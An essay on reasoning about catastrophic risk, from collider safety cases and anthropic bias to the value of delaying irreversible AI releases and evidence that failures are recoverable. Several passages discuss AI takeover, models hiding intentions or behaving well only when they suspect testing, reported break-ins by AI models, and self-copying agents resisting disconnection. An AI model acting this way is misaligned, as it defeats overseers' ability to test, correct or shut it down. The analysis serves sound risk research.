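Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, would create a microscopic black hole that would consume the Earth. The usual reassurance was that cosmic rays already strike the Earth with far more energy. Their collisions can exceed 100 teraelectronvolts (TeV), compared with a maximum of 14 TeV at the LHC.

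That reassurance has a gap. A black hole created by a cosmic ray would be moving at nearly the speed of light and might pass straight through the Earth. Beams in a collider meet head-on, so a black hole created there could be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap it. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, closed the gap with several arguments:

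- Well-supported physics predicts that such black holes would evaporate almost instantly.
- If they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would stop charged black holes even at cosmic-ray speeds, so the survival of both would be evidence of safety after all.
- If they were both stable and uncharged, they would either grow too slowly to matter before the Sun dies, or would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars. These stars are dense enough to stop fast black holes, and astronomers observe white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

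Black holes could lose their charge only through a process that relies on quantum principles similar to those behind evaporation. If physicists are wrong about evaporation, they are probably also wrong about the loss of charge, and the black holes would stay charged. This safety case is much better than one based on two sets of robotaxi tests that share a faulty model of pedestrians, since that one error can invalidate both sets.

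Ord and colleagues praised the review but did not think it should settle the question. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and 6.5 billion people were at risk, the chance of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15% to stay within that limit. They doubted that anyone could assume a figure that low without further argument.

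Giddings and Mangano supply part of one. For the collider to make black holes, gravity would have to become strong at unusually low energies, which most physicists consider unlikely. The black holes would then have to be stable, lose their charge and grow quickly. These are good reasons for a very low figure, although they rely on some of the same physics as the safety argument. They do not justify extreme precision. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that somebody misunderstood the physics must be vastly greater than that.

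### Why survival is weak evidence

The collider has been running since 2009. Anyone who checks its record will find that the Earth survived, because nobody would be left to check if the collider had destroyed it.

The same effect distorts the record of natural disasters. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) describes it with a simple model. Suppose catastrophe strikes 500 of 1,000 inhabited planets, and observers survive on only 50 of those. Of the 550 planets that still have observers, only 50, or 9%, have traces of a past catastrophe, although catastrophe struck 50% of all the planets. If no observers could survive a catastrophe, none would find traces of one, however common it was. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) concludes that estimates based on past frequencies systematically understate the risk of disasters that leave no observers.

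The safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, in the United States, included an estimate of less than two in a billion a year for the chance of creating "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole planet into more of itself. The calculation took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance that it contained a mistake, which is far higher than the risk it estimated. The collider ran for five years before anyone noticed this problem.

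Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out the bias and tried to remove it by using when the Earth formed, instead of its survival, as evidence. They reasoned that if catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that natural catastrophes destroy a planet less than once in a billion years. Others had calculated that the collider added less than a thousandth of the natural risk, so the collider's risk was below one in a trillion a year. A reply, *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, argues that this reasoning contains a fundamental error and that the Earth's formation date is not evidence of how often catastrophes happen.

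The white dwarfs provide better evidence, because one could collapse many light years away without harming the astronomers observing it. AI developers have no equivalent evidence. Civilisation has survived every AI system so far, but that is weak evidence that it would survive a much more capable one, mainly because the earlier systems could not have ended it.

### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies irreversible decisions such as building on wilderness. People can build later on land they leave wild, but they cannot restore the wilderness once they have built on it. Waiting therefore has extra value if they may learn in the meantime what the land is worth.

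Suppose an AI system would bring benefits of £10 billion in each of two years if it is safe. There is a 10% chance that it is unsafe, in which case releasing it would do £100 billion of permanent damage. If the developer releases it now, the expected value is

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = £8 billion.

If a year's research would reveal for certain whether the system is safe, the developer could wait and release it only if it is. The expected value is then

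0.9 × 10 = £9 billion.

Waiting gives up a year of benefits but is still worth £1 billion more than releasing the system immediately. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes this net gain from the value of the information to someone who has already decided to wait. Here the information is worth £9 billion, because without it the developer's best choice in the second year would be not to release the system. The £9 billion overstates the case for delay because it leaves out the £8 billion available from immediate release.

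The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists the opportunity to learn as a condition for this kind of value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. In the example, a test that caught only half of unsafe systems would lower the value of waiting to £4 billion, so the developer would do better to release now. Even if it rejected no safe systems, the test would have to catch at least 90% of unsafe ones for waiting to be worthwhile.

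People learn nothing from delaying a release if nobody uses the time for research, or if the fault would appear only after full release. What they learn is useless if the developer will release the system regardless of the test results, or if a competitor releases a similar one first.

The result changes if the damage is reversible. Suppose the developer could withdraw an unsafe system after it had done £5 billion of damage. Releasing it now would be worth

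0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 5 = £17.5 billion,

almost twice as much as waiting. Much of the disagreement about AI comes down to which of these two cases it resembles.

### The first critical attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI development, think humanity would get no second chance if a sufficiently powerful system failed. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers can safely test an AI only while it is too weak to kill everyone, but the AI that has to be safe is one powerful enough to do so. They compare this to testing a colleague by making him pretend dictator of a town before giving him a country. He may behave well in the town only because the residents can still remove him.

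Developers could test a weaker AI by trying to make it believe it had a real opportunity to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI foolish enough to fall for this is not the one that matters, and that applying the result to a stronger one requires an untested theory of how an AI's mind changes as it becomes more capable. They add that even many successful tests may not help. Newton's laws passed countless tests and would still fail on a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light.

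*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that the book describes accidents with nuclear reactors and spacecraft but leaves out the reactors that worked and the crews that returned safely. In the online discussion of that review, one participant expects AI systems to take on larger roles gradually, with visible failures that grow along the way. This person argues that it would be strange for models to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Another participant replies that developers can fix every failure they see and still not know whether the fixes will work once a takeover is possible.

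The break-ins by Claude models in 2026 support both sides. They happened while the models were still too weak to do irreparable harm, and related behaviour then became much rarer in Anthropic's tests. But a model may behave well in a test only because it suspects it is being tested. Developers are therefore getting early warnings but have trouble confirming that their corrections worked.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can fully test the last step in advance, but that does not mean it will almost certainly fail. Someone might put the chance that earlier lessons fail to carry over at 20%, and the chance that such a failure causes an irrecoverable disaster at 10%. The chance of disaster would then be only 2%. If the disaster would kill all 8 billion people, that is still 160 million expected deaths.

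### Resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that an AI could gain enough control to cause a catastrophe before anyone noticed its faults. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. In their example, a company would stop using a robot that stole paperclips when told to get them quickly, long before putting it in charge of a factory. They also cite driverless cars, where Cruise and Uber fell behind after safety failures and the more cautious Waymo took the lead.

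This is convincing for systems that fail openly, but less so for a system that behaves well until it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect it. These methods help, but so far they have not prevented surprises.

"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. It gives the example of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers thought had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. But waiting before an irreversible decision is valuable when research can resolve the uncertainty, so this definition is a reason to do the research first, if the delay is acceptable.

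They also reject numerical estimates of AI risk because there are no comparable past cases or precise models to base them on. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and that people often have to choose with only rough expert judgements. It also answers the worry known as Pascal's mugging, in which someone wins any argument by claiming a tiny chance of an enormous disaster, by pointing out that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This does not make those probabilities reliable.

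Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it, rather than restricting who can build powerful AI. They want better early warning, stronger computer security, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. These measures would help whether or not a catastrophe is likely. They also favour wide access to AI, including models that anyone can download, because dependence on a few models creates single points of failure. They acknowledge that wide access could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, so releasing downloadable models is harder to reverse than the rest of their plan.

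### The harm of delay

The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that waiting also kills people irreversibly. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligent AI could cure most diseases and ageing. If people now have 40 years left on average, and a successful launch would give them 1,400, launching immediately raises life expectancy as long as the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

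(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x can be as high as 97%.

The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and falls to 33% if AI would add only 20 years. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and Bostrom's later models allow for that reluctance. He also counts only people alive today. He notes that his earlier work, which included future generations, found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

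For many of the parameter values Bostrom tries, the best plan is to develop the system quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full release. He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the finished system. Under his best policies, the system also launches early if it keeps passing tests, and the pause grows longer if it keeps failing. These policies require decision-makers who will stop when a test fails.

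A rough calculation can help decide whether a pause is worthwhile. At the present rate, about 62 million people, or 0.8% of the world's population, die each year. Even if a successful launch would have prevented all of those deaths, waiting a year would save lives overall if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Lowering it from 5% to 3% would easily justify the wait, but lowering it from 0.5% to 0.4% would not. Counting future generations would justify a longer wait. The calculation also makes the disagreement easier to investigate, because the result depends on how much safer a system becomes in a year, which researchers can try to estimate.

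### Evidence that a failure is recoverable

Whether society could recover depends on the particular system and failure. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to run a city's water supply and claims that the city could recover from any mistake. An assessor could ask for evidence that:

- physical limits on the pumps and valves keep a wrong command from poisoning anyone before staff can react;
- separate sensors, which the agent cannot alter, would reveal the problem in time;
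- staff can disconnect the agent without its cooperation;
- the city can run the supply by hand for as long as repairs would take.

Staff can test much of this by rehearsing. If they disconnect the agent successfully in 30 surprise drills, the chance of failure in the next one could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three. The drills also have to continue, because people forget how to run a system by hand once they stop doing it.

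How fast a fault spreads matters as much as how skilled staff are at fixing it. If a fault disables 100 computers an hour and staff take eight hours to stop it, they have 800 to repair. If it starts on one computer and the number doubles every hour, 256 are affected after eight hours and nearly 17 million after a day. A record of recovering from faults that spread at a constant rate is therefore poor evidence that staff could recover from a failure involving an agent that can copy itself.

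A proven means of recovery also protects people when the main safety argument is wrong. Suppose a developer's safety case puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.01%, but there is a 5% chance that the case is flawed and a 2% chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is about 0.11%, just above the 0.1% threshold that Clymer and colleagues use as an example. More tests of the same kind could not lower it much. If a separate shutdown system and working backups cut the 2% to 0.2%, the total would fall to about 0.02%.

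Ord and colleagues recommend checking a risk estimate against smaller, more common accidents that the same model predicts. If a developer expected one break-in to an outside system a year and had ten, nobody should trust its estimate for catastrophes. If it had one, as expected, that would only modestly support the estimate, because a catastrophe might happen in a way that smaller accidents never do.
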